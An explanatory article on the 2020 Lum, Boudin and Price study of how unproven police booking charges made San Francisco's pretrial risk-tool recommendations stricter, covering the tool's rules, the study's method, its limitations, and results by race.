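# Police overbooking and pretrial risk assessment: the 2020 San Francisco study by Kristian Lum, Chesa Boudin and Megan Price

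## How booking charges entered San Francisco's pretrial tool, 2016–2017

The Public Safety Assessment (PSA) is a scoring tool that judges in the United States use to help decide whether, and on what conditions, to release people awaiting trial. The philanthropic organisation Arnold Ventures, formerly the Laura and John Arnold Foundation, developed the tool, and more than 40 jurisdictions had adopted it by 2020. San Francisco began using it on 30 April 2016. Staff add up points based on a person's age, criminal record and current charge to predict how likely the person is to miss court or be arrested again. They then apply local rules to turn these predictions into a recommendation for the judge.

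At that early stage, a police officer has chosen the current charge. In *The impact of overbooking on a pre-trial risk assessment tool* (2020), Kristian Lum, Chesa Boudin and Megan Price studied how the tool's recommendations are affected by overbooking, which means booking someone on more serious charges than the facts warrant. Lum and Price worked at the Human Rights Data Analysis Group. Boudin had been a San Francisco public defender and was the city's district attorney by the time the three presented the work. They measured overbooking by charges that did not end in conviction. In records from the tool's 2016–2017 pilot, such charges made the recommendation stricter in about 27% of cases.

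### From arrest to rebooking

A San Francisco officer who arrests someone for certain low-level misdemeanours can write a citation and let the person go. Otherwise the officer takes the person to the county jail. The police must give the Sheriff, who runs the jail, a legal ground for holding the person, and this is the booking charge. Typically the officer who brings the person in just tells the deputy at the jail what the charges are.

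According to Lum and colleagues, almost nobody reviews an officer's choice of booking charges or tells the officer how it turned out. They write that an officer who finds one illegal gun could book the person for three, or in an extreme case for murder. This example is an anecdote from one author's experience as a public defender. It shows how wide officers' discretion is, but not how often they use it this way.

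The district attorney's office makes the first check on booking charges. About 48 hours after booking, it decides whether to file charges and which ones, a step called rebooking. In theory, prosecutors drop inflated charges at this point and keep those the evidence supports. The timing follows from section 825 of California's Penal Code, which requires the authorities to bring a person in custody before a judge for arraignment, the first court hearing, within 48 hours, not counting Sundays and holidays.

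In *Buffin et al v. City and County of San Francisco et al* (2019), a case about the city's money bail, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California cited a count of 42,672 felony charges from 2016 to 2018. Prosecutors dropped 10,923 of these at or before rebooking and reduced another 441 to misdemeanours, together a little over a quarter of the total. A dropped charge is not necessarily an inflated one, since prosecutors also drop charges that they believe but cannot prove.

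San Francisco police arrested Riana Buffin, the lead plaintiff, on a Monday in October 2015, before the city had the PSA, and booked her for grand theft and conspiracy. The bail schedule set bail at $15,000 for each charge, which she could not pay. The district attorney decided not to file charges, and the jail released her on Wednesday night, after about 46 hours, without a court appearance. She lost her job at the Oakland airport because of the detention. Release therefore already depended on booking charges before 2016, since the bail schedule set the amount of bail by those charges alone.

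One purpose of the PSA was to get low-risk people out of jail faster, so staff produce their reports within 24 hours, while prosecutors are still deciding on charges. Lum and colleagues point out that if staff waited for rebooking, everyone would sit in jail for days, including the people the tool might have helped release.

This argument seems strongest for people whom a duty judge may release before arraignment. For everyone else, a judge first considers the report at arraignment, after the prosecutor has decided on charges, so staff could in principle redo the assessment using the new charges. But even in those cases, at least in later years, staff seem to have prepared assessments before the prosecutor decided. The San Francisco Sheriff's Office, in *Implementation of Pre-Arraignment Release Timelines per the Buffin Injunction* (2020), counted 1,477 bookings between 20 February and 31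 May 2020 for which staff prepared assessments for the arraignment court. In 940 of them, prosecutors then discharged the case, dismissed it in favour of a motion to revoke parole or probation, or reduced it to a misdemeanour. That share is no guide to 2016, because emergency rules during the first wave of COVID-19 had already taken many minor cases out of the count.

### Race and the booking charge

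Booking charges in San Francisco differed by race. In *Examining Racial Disparities in Criminal Case Outcomes among Indigent Defendants* (2017), Owens, Kerrison and Da Silveira followed 10,753 of the city public defender's 2011–2014 cases from booking to outcome. Police booked Black defendants on an average of 1.81 felonies and White defendants on 1.46. On a measure that combines the number of charges with their seriousness, Black defendants' bookings were 48% more severe than White defendants'. After adjustment for age, sex, criminal record and neighbourhood, the gap was still 46%. For Latinx defendants, the same adjustment reduced the gap in severity from 18% to 2%.

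Prosecutors neither widened nor closed the gap in charges between Black and White defendants. They added 26% more felonies to Black defendants' cases than to White defendants' cases, but differences in booking charges more than account for this. They also reduced felonies to misdemeanours less often for Black defendants (23%, against 31% for White defendants), but that difference is also not statistically significant after accounting for criminal record and booking charges. The charges police chose at booking explain nearly half of the Black–White gap in felony convictions.

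Court records contain the charge but not what the defendant did, a major limitation of the study that Owens and colleagues acknowledge. If Black and White defendants had on average done different things, some, or conceivably all, of the gap would reflect that difference rather than the officers' choices. The data do establish that the gap is already present at booking, before a prosecutor has looked at the case. Staff also take the charge for the PSA at that stage.

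### Nine factors and three predictions

The Laura and John Arnold Foundation published the tool's nine factors and their weights in *Public Safety Assessment* (2016). Staff use them to calculate two scores from 1 to 6. The failure-to-appear score predicts missed court dates, and the new-arrest score predicts any new arrest. Staff also use the factors to set the violence flag, a yes-or-no prediction of a new violent arrest. The table has eleven rows because two of the factors have a variant with its own points.

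| Factor | Failure-to-appear points | New-arrest points | Violence-flag points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current charge is violent | – | – | 2 |
| Current charge is violent and person is 20 or younger | – | – | 1 more |
| Age 22 or younger | – | 2 | – |
| Another charge already pending | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Any prior conviction | 1 | – | 1 |
| Prior misdemeanour conviction | – | 1 | – |
| Prior felony conviction | – | 1 | – |
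| Prior violent convictions | – | 1 for one or two; 2 for three or more | 1 for one or two; 2 for three or more |
| Missed court dates in past two years | 2 for one; 4 for two or more | 1 for one; 2 for two or more | – |
| Missed court date more than two years ago | 1 | – | – |
| Prior sentence to incarceration | – | 2 | – |

Staff then convert the points into scores. The conversion below comes from Advancing Pretrial Policy & Research's *Public Safety Assessment* (2020), a later guide to the tool with the same weights.

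| Score | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Failure-to-appear points | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3–4 | 5–6 | 7 |
| New-arrest points | 0 | 1–2 | 3–4 | 5–6 | 7–8 | 9–13 |

Neither six-point score uses the current charge, so the officer's choice of booking charge doesn't affect either one. It can affect the violence flag, which is applied at four points. A violent booking charge adds two points, or three if the person is 20 or younger. Without a violent booking charge, a person can reach four points only with a pending charge and three or more violent convictions. For everyone else who is flagged, the violent booking charge is part of the reason.

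The PSA has its own list of violent offences for California, with more than 200 charge codes. Skog and Lacoe note in *Validation of the PSA in San Francisco* that this list is broader than the state's penal code and includes, for instance, misdemeanour battery. In *Public Safety Assessment Tool (PSA) Violent Offense Flag* (2025), the Chief Probation Officers of California instruct counties not to substitute a definition from state law or local policy.

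### From scores to a recommendation

A working group from the city's Superior Court, Sheriff, district attorney, public defender and conflict counsel (lawyers who step in when the public defender has a conflict of interest) wrote the rules that convert these predictions into advice. The result, the decision-making framework, has four possible recommendations, from the mildest to the strictest:

- No Active Supervision: release on the person's own recognisance, that is, on a promise to return, with reminders of court dates.
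- Minimum Supervision: the same, plus a phone check-in twice a week.
- Assertive Case Management: four check-ins a week, at least two of them in person, and an assessment of the person's needs.
- Release Not Recommended.

During the pilot, staff reached one of these in four steps.

1. They calculate the two scores and the violence flag.
2. They check for an exclusion, which takes the case straight to Release Not Recommended. The exclusion list consists of murder and voluntary manslaughter; robbery and carjacking; torture and aggravated mayhem; sexual assault, domestic violence and stalking where the charge is a felony; breach of a protective order in a domestic violence case; and escape. Attempts, conspiracies and solicitations count too, as does failing to appear on such a charge. A violent booking charge together with the violence flag is also an exclusion, whatever the offence, and so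 is extradition on the current charge.
3. If there is no exclusion, they look up the two scores in a six-by-six matrix, which gives an initial recommendation.
4. They check for a bump-up, which raises that recommendation by one level. The bump-up list covers violation of other protective orders, person-to-person sex crimes, arson, use of a weapon, caustic chemical, flammable substance or explosive, felonies that inflict great bodily injury, and misdemeanour domestic violence or stalking. A person with the violence flag whose booking charge is not violent also moves up one level.

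The charge affects the recommendation in only one cell of the step-three matrix. For someone with a failure-to-appear score of 5 and a new-arrest score of 4, the recommendation is Release Not Recommended if any booking charge is a felony or a violent misdemeanour, and Assertive Case Management if not. A felony that appears on neither list can therefore change the recommendation. Lum and colleagues suspect that some staff applied this rule only to violent felonies. They also found that the weapons rule was applied inconsistently. Some people booked for wielding an imitation firearm got a bump-up and others did not.

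A booking charge can change the result in four ways, and only the violence flag belongs to the statistical part of the tool. The exclusion list, the bump-up list and the split cell are policy, as is the rest of the matrix. Skog and Lacoe say local rules of this kind reflect how much pretrial risk a place will tolerate and have no empirical basis of their own. In slides for a talk on the study, Lum and colleagues listed the exclusions and bump-ups under "based on politics".

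Faddoul, Ruhrmann and Lee (2020), in *A Risk Assessment of a Pretrial Risk Assessment Tool*, argue that such rules do not belong in a risk tool, because a judge can see a murder charge without software and hard-coding human intuitions about charges undermines the point of prediction. (Boudin was one of their interviewees, so the two critiques are not wholly independent.) But state law also draws lines by charge, barring people accused of certain offences from release on their own recognisance before a hearing or arraignment. A county that builds similar lines into its framework is hardly unusual, and the stronger complaint is about how the rules are presented.

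Lum and colleagues warn that a judge who sees only the final level may mistake it for a measurement of risk when the last step or two came from the charge alone.

The level matters because judges usually follow it, though they are free to ignore it. Skog and Lacoe found that between May 2016 and December 2019, judges kept 73% of people with a Release Not Recommended result in custody through the first arraignment. By then, judges had also released 70% of those the framework favoured for release.

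### Two worked examples

For example, a 30-year-old with one pending case, no convictions and no missed court dates would get one failure-to-appear point and three new-arrest points for the pending charge. Those points convert to scores of 2 and 3. The matrix entry for that pair is No Active Supervision, the lowest level.

Now suppose the police book this person for robbery. Robbery counts as violent, so the charge adds two points to the violence total and the pending case adds one. The total of three is one short of the flag, but robbery is on the exclusion list, so the recommendation still becomes Release Not Recommended. Suppose the case then ends in a conviction for theft, which is not violent and is on neither list. An assessment run on the theft alone would have stayed at No Active Supervision. The two recommendations are at opposite ends of the scale, although the scores are 2 and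 3 in both assessments.

The violence flag can produce the same jump with a much less serious charge. Another 30-year-old, for example, might have no pending charges and no missed court dates, but one past conviction for a violent felony that led to a sentence of incarceration. The conviction adds one failure-to-appear point, for a score of 2. It also adds four new-arrest points, for a score of 3: one for the felony, one for the violence and two for the incarceration. This person starts in the same cell of the matrix, at No Active Supervision.

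The record also gives two violence points, one for having a conviction and one for its being violent. If the police book the person for theft, the total stays at two, there is no flag, and the recommendation remains at the lowest level. If they book the person for simple assault, a misdemeanour on neither the exclusion list nor the bump-up list, the charge adds two points and the flag goes up:

1 (prior conviction) + 1 (prior violent conviction) + 2 (violent booking charge) = 4

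Because the person has both a violent booking charge and the flag, step two applies and the result is Release Not Recommended. The assault charge counts twice, first towards the flag and then as the violent charge that step two requires alongside it. For someone of the same age with no record, the same booking would add two points but would not raise the flag or change the recommendation.

If a thief shoves a shop guard, the officer who responds might plausibly write down theft, assault or robbery. For the second person in these examples, two of those three charges lead to Release Not Recommended.

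## How the study isolated the effect of charges that were not proved

In the worked examples, the person's record stays the same and only the charge changes. Lum and colleagues made the same comparison with real cases by calculating each person's recommendation twice, once from the charges the police booked and once from the charges that ended in a conviction. They then counted how often the booked charges led to a stricter recommendation.

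The San Francisco Public Defender's Office, where Boudin had worked, saved its clients' PSA forms during the pilot and supplied them for the study. Lum and Price handled the statistics. By the time Lum presented the paper in Barcelona on 29 January 2020, according to the Human Rights Data Analysis Group's *Overbooking's Impact on Pre-Trial Risk Assessment Tools*, Boudin had become district attorney, in charge of the office that reviews booking charges. In *Assessing Risk Assessment in San Francisco*, Price later listed continuing work with both the Public Defender's and District Attorney's offices.

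The calculations follow written rules, so Boudin's background matters mainly for the choice of what counts as an unfair charge, which is the most disputable part of the study.

### Linking forms to court cases

The Public Defender's Office provided 2,450 forms from mid-2016 to mid-2017 as scanned images, and the team had the contents typed into a spreadsheet. Each form lists the two risk scores, the violence flag, the booking charges, any exclusion or bump-up, and the recommendation. The forms don't include case outcomes, so Lum and colleagues obtained court records on everyone who came into contact with the city's courts in the same period. These records cover about 70,000 charges, with an outcome code for each.

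Both sets of records use the same identification number for a person. For each form, the team looked for court cases under that number with an arrest date from one day before to two days after the date on the form. Usually they found just one. If there were several, they chose the case that contained the first charge on the form, and used the second charge to break ties. If that still left more than one, they kept them all and pooled the charges. When a form had no match, they searched for one by hand and found, for instance, that someone had swapped the day and the month on one form.

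The team dropped 64 incomplete records, 419 duplicates and 31 forms that they could not match with confidence. That should leave 1,936 records, but they report 1,916 and do not explain the other 20. Those 20 could change the main result by no more than about one percentage point. The results also exclude cases in which any charge was still open, which leaves 88.3% of the records, or about 1,690 cases.

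The sample also includes only clients of the San Francisco Public Defender's Office, so people with private lawyers or conflict counsel are missing. The office represents about 75% of the people whom the district attorney charges, according to its *Racial Justice* page. The sample may also include few arrests that prosecutors dropped straight away, since prosecutors often make that decision before the office has a client, as Owens and colleagues note. If so, the study misses some of the cases in which every booking charge was dropped, and its estimate would be too low for everyone assessed.

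### Rebuilding the tool in code

Lum and colleagues then wrote a program that applies the PSA's charge rules. It uses the two six-point scores and the criminal history from the form, along with the booking charges from the court records, to work out the violence flag, any exclusion or bump-up, and the final recommendation. They tested it by comparing its output with what staff had written on the forms.

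The program's results matched the forms on the violence flag in 99.3% of cases and on exclusions in 99.4%. They matched on bump-ups in 99.7% of cases, counting only people without an exclusion, because an exclusion already leads to the strictest level. The final recommendation matched less often, in 97.4% of cases, and on about 50 forms the program's recommendation differed from the staff's.

Nearly all of those disagreements were in the split cell of the matrix, where staff seem to have read the rule in different ways. Outside that cell, agreement was 99.5%. Most of the other mismatches arose because the booking charges in the court records differed slightly from those on the form. Staff also disagreed about whether carrying a loaded gun counted as using a weapon.

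This is a good check on the program, but it doesn't test whether staff calculated the two risk scores correctly, because the program copies those scores from the form. An error in a score would enter both of the program's calculations, so it could not by itself create a difference between them. Lum and colleagues also compared the program's two results with each other, not with the recommendation on the form, because comparing with the form would have made some inconsistencies among staff look like effects of the charges.

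### Running it again with conviction charges

In the second run, the program uses only conviction charges, meaning charges from the assessed arrest that ended in a guilty plea or a guilty verdict. The two six-point scores stay the same because neither depends on the charge, but the program recalculates everything else. If no charge from the arrest ended in conviction, no charge remains that could trigger an exclusion or bump-up or count as violent. If the 30-year-old booked for robbery in the earlier example were acquitted, the recommendation would change from Release Not Recommended to No Active Supervision.

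Restricting the count to the assessed arrest affects people with several open cases. For example, someone facing a robbery case and a burglary case may plead guilty to the burglary in exchange for the prosecutor dropping the robbery case. According to the San Francisco District Attorney's Office's *District Attorney Case Resolutions* dataset, the court records cases dropped this way as "Guilty Plea to Other Charge". In the robbery assessment, the study treats this person as not convicted of any charge.

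Lum and colleagues acknowledge that others might define conviction charges differently. They repeated the analysis without cases of this kind and found lower numbers, but wrote that "qualitatively the results were the same". They did not publish the lower numbers, so it is hard to know how much their definition matters.

### Conviction as the benchmark

KTVU's *Black people in San Francisco treated unfairly starting at booking stage* describes a case of the kind the study was designed to count. Leslie Elliott, a 65-year-old resident of the Tenderloin district, faced six charges, including mayhem and assault with a deadly weapon. Her public defender said the weapon was a cup of coffee that Elliott had accidentally spilled on another woman. She was convicted only of resisting arrest, a misdemeanour. Under the framework, the weapon charge would bring a bump-up, while resisting arrest is on neither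 list.

Police often have good grounds for charges that end without a conviction, because they need only probable cause to arrest someone, while a conviction requires proof beyond a reasonable doubt. A police spokesman made this point to KTVU in response to the study by Owens and colleagues. Boudin's office later said much the same in a fact sheet on domestic violence, explaining that it could not prosecute every arrest because it had to meet a higher standard of proof than the police (San Francisco District Attorney's Office, 2022). It most often declined such cases because the police had not provided enough evidence. Felony domestic violence is on the exclusion list, so a booking made on good grounds can lead to Release Not Recommended even if the case later fails.

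Lum and colleagues concede that a defendant may have committed the offence and still be acquitted because the defence just barely establishes reasonable doubt. But acquittals are probably a small part of the problem. Just under 59% of the public defender cases that Owens and colleagues examined ended in a conviction, and 91% of those convictions involved at least one guilty plea. Police booked an average of about 2.7 charges per case and prosecutors added about one more, but only about 0.7 ended in conviction. In a system that relies on plea bargains, prosecutors routinely drop charges to get a plea, including some they could have proved.

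Diversion may be a bigger problem for the benchmark. In a diversion programme, a defendant accepts treatment, services or other conditions, and the prosecutor or court usually drops the case once the defendant completes them. The San Francisco District Attorney's Office's *SFDA Diversion Data Summary* (2022) gives outcomes for Neighborhood Courts, a programme that mostly takes misdemeanours before prosecutors file charges. Among people who completed it, 883 cases ended in discharge by prosecutors, 350 in dismissal and five in conviction. Few of these people are likely to have had a PSA, since many had received only a citation, but the figures show that successful diversion usually appears in the records as a discharge or dismissal.

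The best figures for people booked into jail come from *Understanding Racial and Ethnic Disparities From Arrest to Sentencing* (Kotlaja, Jensen and colleagues, 2026), which traced 11,111 San Francisco cases from 2015 to 2023 in which prosecutors had filed charges. It found that about 27% of the cases went to diversion, 51% ended in conviction without diversion, and 22% had neither outcome. More than half of the cases outside the conviction group were therefore diversions.

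That share is probably too high for the pilot period. Diversion became more common during the pandemic, and some diverted people fail their programme and are convicted. Kotlaja and colleagues also left out 8,197 cases with incomplete records. Still, diversion was already common before the pandemic. About a quarter of cases filed between 2008 and 2018 led to a referral, according to the California Policy Lab's *SF Diversion Program* page.

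Lum and colleagues do not report diverted cases separately. They would have excluded anyone still in a diversion programme at the time of the analysis, along with the other open cases. Anyone who had finished a programme would generally count as not convicted, even if the police had chosen the right charge.

Probation and parole create a similar problem. When someone under supervision is arrested again, prosecutors can ask the court to revoke the supervision instead of filing a new case. The San Francisco District Attorney's Office explains in its data notes that when it files such a motion, it has filed no new charges for the arrest and is seeking a further sanction for the old conviction. The person may go to jail for the conduct that led to the arrest, but the arrest produces no conviction charge.

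There is no good count of these revocation motions for the pilot year. Salem (2022), in *San Francisco D.A's New Website Tracks Arrests and Prosecutions*, reported that the district attorney's office filed new charges in about 72% of arrests and took some kind of action in about 85%. The 13-point difference includes revocation motions and other steps, such as sending a case back for more investigation. If the pilot year was similar, revocation would account for at most about one arrest in eight.

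The benchmark also depends on who is district attorney. Conviction rates fell and diversion rates rose under Boudin, according to a San Francisco Chronicle analysis reposted by OccupySF. Mission Local reported that both trends reversed under his successor, Brooke Jenkins. Even if officers had booked people the same way under both, this method would probably have shown more overbooking under Boudin than under Jenkins.

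Looking only at cases that ended in a conviction reduces these problems, because it removes full acquittals, dismissals and successful diversions. A table from an earlier draft, reproduced in the slides by Lum and colleagues, gives figures for these cases: 35% had an exclusion under the booking charges and 14% under the conviction charges. This gap of 21 percentage points is almost as large as the 23-point gap for all cases in the same draft. That is fairly strong evidence that the effect does not come mainly from acquittals, dismissals and diversions. The comparison cannot distinguish inflated charges from sound ones that prosecutors dropped in a plea bargain.

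### Why the error runs both ways

Lum and colleagues reply that the benchmark can also miss overbooking, because an inflated charge may end in conviction. Prosecutors often file the same charges that the police booked, and plea negotiations start from those charges. Someone booked for robbery after doing something closer to theft may be offered a plea to robbery, or to a lesser charge that is still too serious. Under the study's method, a conviction on either charge would count as proof that the charge was fair.

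Detention can have the same effect. Lum and colleagues cite five studies, one of them co-authored by Lum, which found that pretrial detention leads some people to plead guilty who would otherwise have avoided conviction. The tool itself could contribute to this if an inflated charge leads to a stricter recommendation, a judge follows it, and the person pleads guilty to get out of jail. The charge that caused the detention would then count as substantiated.

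The local evidence for this reply is suggestive at best. Owens and colleagues found a link between booking charges and felony convictions that is consistent with anchoring, but differences in conduct could also produce it. The counts from Kotlaja and colleagues show no obvious effect of detention on conviction. Among people who were not diverted, about 69% of those detained and 71% of those released were convicted. This comparison is a weak test because it does not adjust for differences between the cases and it counts any stay longer than zero days as detention.

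Both kinds of error exist, but nobody has measured either well enough to say that they cancel out. It seems safer to read the study's 27% as the share of cases in which charges that were not proved made the recommendation stricter. In its summary, the Human Rights Data Analysis Group made a stronger claim, using "overbooked" for anyone booked on charges without enough factual support for a conviction. The data cannot show that this was true of every case in the 27%.

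The charges prosecutors filed would have been a useful second benchmark. The court data included them, but Lum and colleagues report no run that used them. Filed charges have their own biases, since prosecutors may copy inflated booking charges. But they come before most plea bargaining and post-filing diversion, and would show how often the recommendation would have changed if staff had waited about two days for them.

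### Direction, size and the statistical tests

Lum and colleagues do not discuss how much their method determines the direction of the result. Removing charges can never make the recommendation under these rules stricter. It can remove an exclusion, a violence flag or a bump-up for a listed offence. It can add a bump-up only when a person keeps the violence flag but loses the violent charge, and that person was already at the strictest level because of an exclusion. The second run can be stricter only if the person is convicted of something more serious than the booking charges, for instance because prosecutors added a charge.

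Based on the published figures, this seems to have been rare. Exclusions disappeared in 20.9% of cases when the program switched to conviction charges, while the overall exclusion rate fell by 20.7 points, so new exclusions appeared in about 0.2% of cases. New bump-ups were more common, at about 2.4%, but many of these may be reductions from an exclusion to a bump-up. For example, a person booked for felony domestic violence but convicted of a misdemeanour loses an exclusion and gains a bump-up.

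The study's design therefore nearly guaranteed that booking charges would give stricter recommendations on average, as they would in almost any court system where some serious charges end without a conviction. The real finding is how often booking charges led to a stricter recommendation, since that could have been 2% or 50% of the time.

The statistical tests only assess whether there is any difference at all. Lum and colleagues used a difference-of-proportions test for exclusions and a Wilcoxon rank-sum test for recommendations, and reported p-values below 0.001 after correcting for multiple comparisons. Both tests are designed for two independent groups, such as two sets of defendants, but here both sets of results belong to the same people.

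A paired test would fit better. McNemar's test, for example, uses only the cases whose result changes and checks whether the changes are equally common in both directions. Going by the published percentages, about 350 cases had an exclusion only under the booking charges and a handful only under the conviction charges. That difference would be statistically significant under any reasonable test, so the choice of test does not change the conclusion.

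A margin of error would have been more informative than the p-values. Treating the roughly 1,690 cases as a simple random sample gives the 27% figure a margin of about plus or minus two percentage points. The choice of which missing convictions to count could plausibly change the figure by more than two points.

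## What the study found, overall and by race

The main results cover about 1,690 cases, the 88.3% of records in which the court had settled every charge. Lum and colleagues counted the exclusions, bump-ups and violence flags in these cases, first with the booking charges and then with the conviction charges. They also numbered the four recommendations from 1 (No Active Supervision) to 4 (Release Not Recommended) and took the average.

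| | Booking charges | Conviction charges | Difference | Cases stricter under booking charges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exclusion | 29.4% | 8.7% | 20.7 points | 20.9% |
| Bump-up | 23.7% | 9.1% | 14.6 points | 17.0% |
| Violence flag | 20.2% | 9.3% | 10.8 points | 10.9% |
| Recommendation (average level) | 3.0 | 2.5 | 0.5 levels | 27.4% |

The study's main result is the 27.4% in the last row, or roughly 460 assessments in which charges that did not end in a conviction made the recommendation stricter.

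About seven in ten exclusions and about seven in ten bump-ups disappeared when the program used only conviction charges. Only a little over half of the violence flags disappeared, probably because the PSA's list of violent offences is so broad. If the police book someone for felony assault and the case ends in a conviction for misdemeanour battery, the charge still counts as violent.

The last two columns differ because a few cases gained an exclusion or a bump-up under the conviction charges, so the fall in the overall rate understates how many cases lost one.

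The average level also does not show how many people were affected. It would differ by half a level if half of the recommendations moved by one level, or if a sixth of them moved by three. Since 27.4% of recommendations became stricter, those must have moved by nearly two levels on average. A bump-up adds only one level, so exclusions must account for much of the effect.

Skog and Lacoe's larger dataset gives a rough check on the size of the result. It covers 13,411 people who were assessed between May 2016 and December 2019 and charged by prosecutors. The charge rules changed the recommendation for 33% of those who stayed in jail until their case ended and 26% of those released earlier, or about 28% overall. Because that figure includes charges that led to a conviction, it should be well above the 2020 study's 27%, but it is only about one percentage point higher.

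Part of the explanation may be that Skog and Lacoe left out arrests that prosecutors dropped without filing charges. The public defender's clients may also have faced more serious booking charges than other people. If so, unproven charges probably made a somewhat smaller share of recommendations stricter across the city than in the study's sample.

### Cases that ended without a conviction

If nearly all of the 27% came from cases with no conviction, the study would have found little about people convicted of something less serious than the booking charge.

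The published paper's check only partly addresses this. It gave lower numbers after removing people who had pleaded guilty only to charges from another case, but it still included people with acquittals, outright dismissals or completed diversions.

The draft table in the slides by Lum and colleagues is more useful because it gives separate results for cases that ended in a conviction.

| | All cases, booking charges | All cases, conviction charges | Convicted only, booking charges | Convicted only, conviction charges |
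|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exclusion | 30.3% | 7.5% | 35.0% | 14.0% |
| Bump-up | 23.7% | 8.2% | 24.1% | 13.7% |
| Average level | 3.0 | 2.4 | 3.1 | 2.7 |

Apart from rare extraditions, cases without a conviction cannot have an exclusion in the second run. The 7.5% exclusion rate for all cases must therefore come almost entirely from the convicted group, where the rate is 14%. That implies that about 54% of cases ended in a conviction, not far from the just under 59% that Owens and colleagues found for the public defender's earlier cases.

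If cases without a conviction make up 54% of all cases and have a gap of 21 points, they contribute about 11 points to the overall gap of 23, or about half of the effect on exclusions. By the same calculation, they account for nearly two-thirds of the effect on bump-ups. These figures are approximate because the draft's results for all cases differ from the published ones by about a point.

### Black and non-Black defendants

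Lum and colleagues used only two racial categories because the court records were too inconsistent for more. They checked whether the race code stayed the same for people with more than one arrest record. For people coded as Black at least once, an average of 98.4% of their records had that code. For people coded as Hispanic at least once, the figure was 48.4%, and an average of 35.7% of their records had the code for White.

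San Francisco's police records also misclassified some people's race. According to the local public broadcaster KQED, a police computer system dating from 1972 had only the categories Black, White and other, and officers had been entering Latinos as White and Asians as other. The court's codes were more detailed, but some of the misclassification may have started with the police.

| | Group | Booking charges | Conviction charges | Cases stricter under booking charges |
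|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exclusion | Black | 33.9% | 9.7% | 24.5% |
| | Non-Black | 25.9% | 7.9% | 18.1% |
| Bump-up | Black | 24.3% | 10.3% | 16.9% |
| | Non-Black | 23.2% | 8.2% | 17.0% |
| Violence flag | Black | 25.7% | 11.5% | 14.5% |
| | Non-Black | 15.9% | 7.7% | 8.2% |
| Recommendation (average level) | Black | 3.1 | 2.6 | 27.2% |
| | Non-Black | 2.9 | 2.4 | 27.5% |

Unproven charges led to more exclusions and many more violence flags for Black defendants, but they raised the final recommendation about equally often in both groups. The average recommendation was about 0.2 levels stricter for Black defendants whether the program used booking charges or conviction charges. Using conviction charges would have lowered the average by half a level in both groups.

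The paper's significance tests compare booking charges with conviction charges within each group, but do not compare the groups with each other. The overall percentages imply that the sample had about 740 cases with Black defendants and 950 with non-Black defendants. With groups of that size, the gaps in exclusions and flags are too large to plausibly be due to chance. The difference in final recommendations has a margin of error of about four points either way, so the study could easily have missed a modest gap.

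Black defendants had more unproven exclusions mainly because they had more exclusions at booking. Among defendants booked with an exclusion, it went unproven for 72% of Black defendants and 70% of non-Black defendants. If officers had inflated charges much more often for Black people, and the courts had reliably removed those charges, the difference should have been larger. The small difference is weak evidence against such a pattern, since an inflated charge can also end in a guilty plea.

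Criminal records may explain part of the gap in exclusions, since a booking for simple assault leads to exclusion if the person's record is long enough. Lum and colleagues do not separate these exclusions from those for listed offences such as robbery.

Among the released people whom Skog and Lacoe studied, about 16% of Black people had the violence flag, compared with 11% of White and 6% of Latinx people. An unproven violent charge would therefore have triggered an exclusion more often for Black defendants even if officers had booked everyone the same way. These figures also suggest that the study's gap in flags would have been smaller if it had compared Black defendants only with White defendants.

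### Why the gap disappears in the final recommendation

Lum and colleagues attribute the equal effect on recommendations to a ceiling, because no recommendation can be higher than Release Not Recommended. Suppose police book someone whose two risk scores already lead to that result for robbery, and the prosecutor later drops the case. The robbery charge creates an exclusion, but the matrix would have given Release Not Recommended without it. The study therefore counts an unproven exclusion but no change in the recommendation.

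The ceiling can also matter for someone who starts at the second-highest level, Assertive Case Management. Suppose the police book this person for felony domestic violence and the case ends in a conviction for misdemeanour domestic violence. The felony is on the exclusion list, so the recommendation becomes Release Not Recommended. The misdemeanour is on the bump-up list, which raises the recommendation by one level, so it would have led to the same result. For someone who starts at No Active Supervision, the misdemeanour would lead to Minimum Supervision and the felony to Release Not Recommended, which is two levels stricter.

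In the study's sample, Black defendants were more likely to start at one of the top two levels, so the ceiling kept more of their unproven exclusions from having an effect. In Skog and Lacoe's data on released people, Black people also tended to have higher new-arrest scores. About 54% of them scored 4 or more, compared with 44% of White people and 33% of Latinx people. Average failure-to-appear scores were about the same for Black and White people.

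The ceiling is a convincing explanation, but Lum and colleagues do not report how many cases it affected. Some charges may also trigger two rules. Assault with a knife is a bump-up charge for anyone, and for a person with the violence flag it is also an exclusion. If the program recorded both, one unproven charge would add to two of the percentages in the table but could change only one recommendation. This would have happened more often to Black defendants, because more of them had the flag. The published percentages don't show how much of the pattern comes from this overlap and how much from the ceiling.

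### What a different matrix would change

*Triage Score* (2026), a paper on a different kind of pretrial tool, explains that each jurisdiction sets its own matrix. The equal effect on recommendations may therefore not hold outside San Francisco.

If the matrix were more lenient and never went above Minimum Supervision on the scores alone, every unproven exclusion would make the recommendation stricter, because even a person who kept a bump-up would otherwise reach only Assertive Case Management. With San Francisco's figures, this would affect 24.5% of Black defendants and 18.1% of non-Black defendants. Counting people who had only an unproven bump-up could widen or narrow that gap of more than six points.

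Lum and colleagues warn that a reform meant to release more people could expose a racial gap in this way. But the reform would not have made anyone's recommendation stricter. Some people who used to get Release Not Recommended because of their scores would now get it because of an unproven charge, while others would move to a milder level. A city that tracked only the effect of unproven charges might conclude that its new matrix was less fair to Black defendants, even if more of them got a recommendation for release.

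### What judges see besides the recommendation

Judges in San Francisco see more than the final recommendation level. Faddoul and colleagues describe court reports that show the inputs, the risk scores and the matrix, and Lum and colleagues say the reports also show any exclusion, bump-up or violence flag. If two defendants both receive Release Not Recommended, a judge might be more willing to release the one without a flag. Unproven charges could then contribute to a racial gap in detention even though they raised the recommendation equally often for both groups.

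Lum and colleagues had no data on judges' decisions, so they could not test this. In Skog and Lacoe's data, people with the violence flag were about 21 percentage points more likely to stay in jail until their case ended, after adjustment for race and the two risk scores. But the flag also makes the recommendation stricter, so judges may have been responding to the recommendation rather than the flag.

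## Booking charges as an input: evidence and practice, 2020–2026

If judges do respond to the recommendation, an officer who knows the charge rules could influence whether a person goes home. Lum and colleagues warn in their conclusion that when someone's conduct could fit several offences, an officer could pick the most serious one to get a stricter recommendation. They present this as a theoretical possibility. Their data could not have revealed it, because an inflated charge looks the same in the records whether the officer wanted to influence the tool, wanted to give prosecutors leverage or misread what happened.

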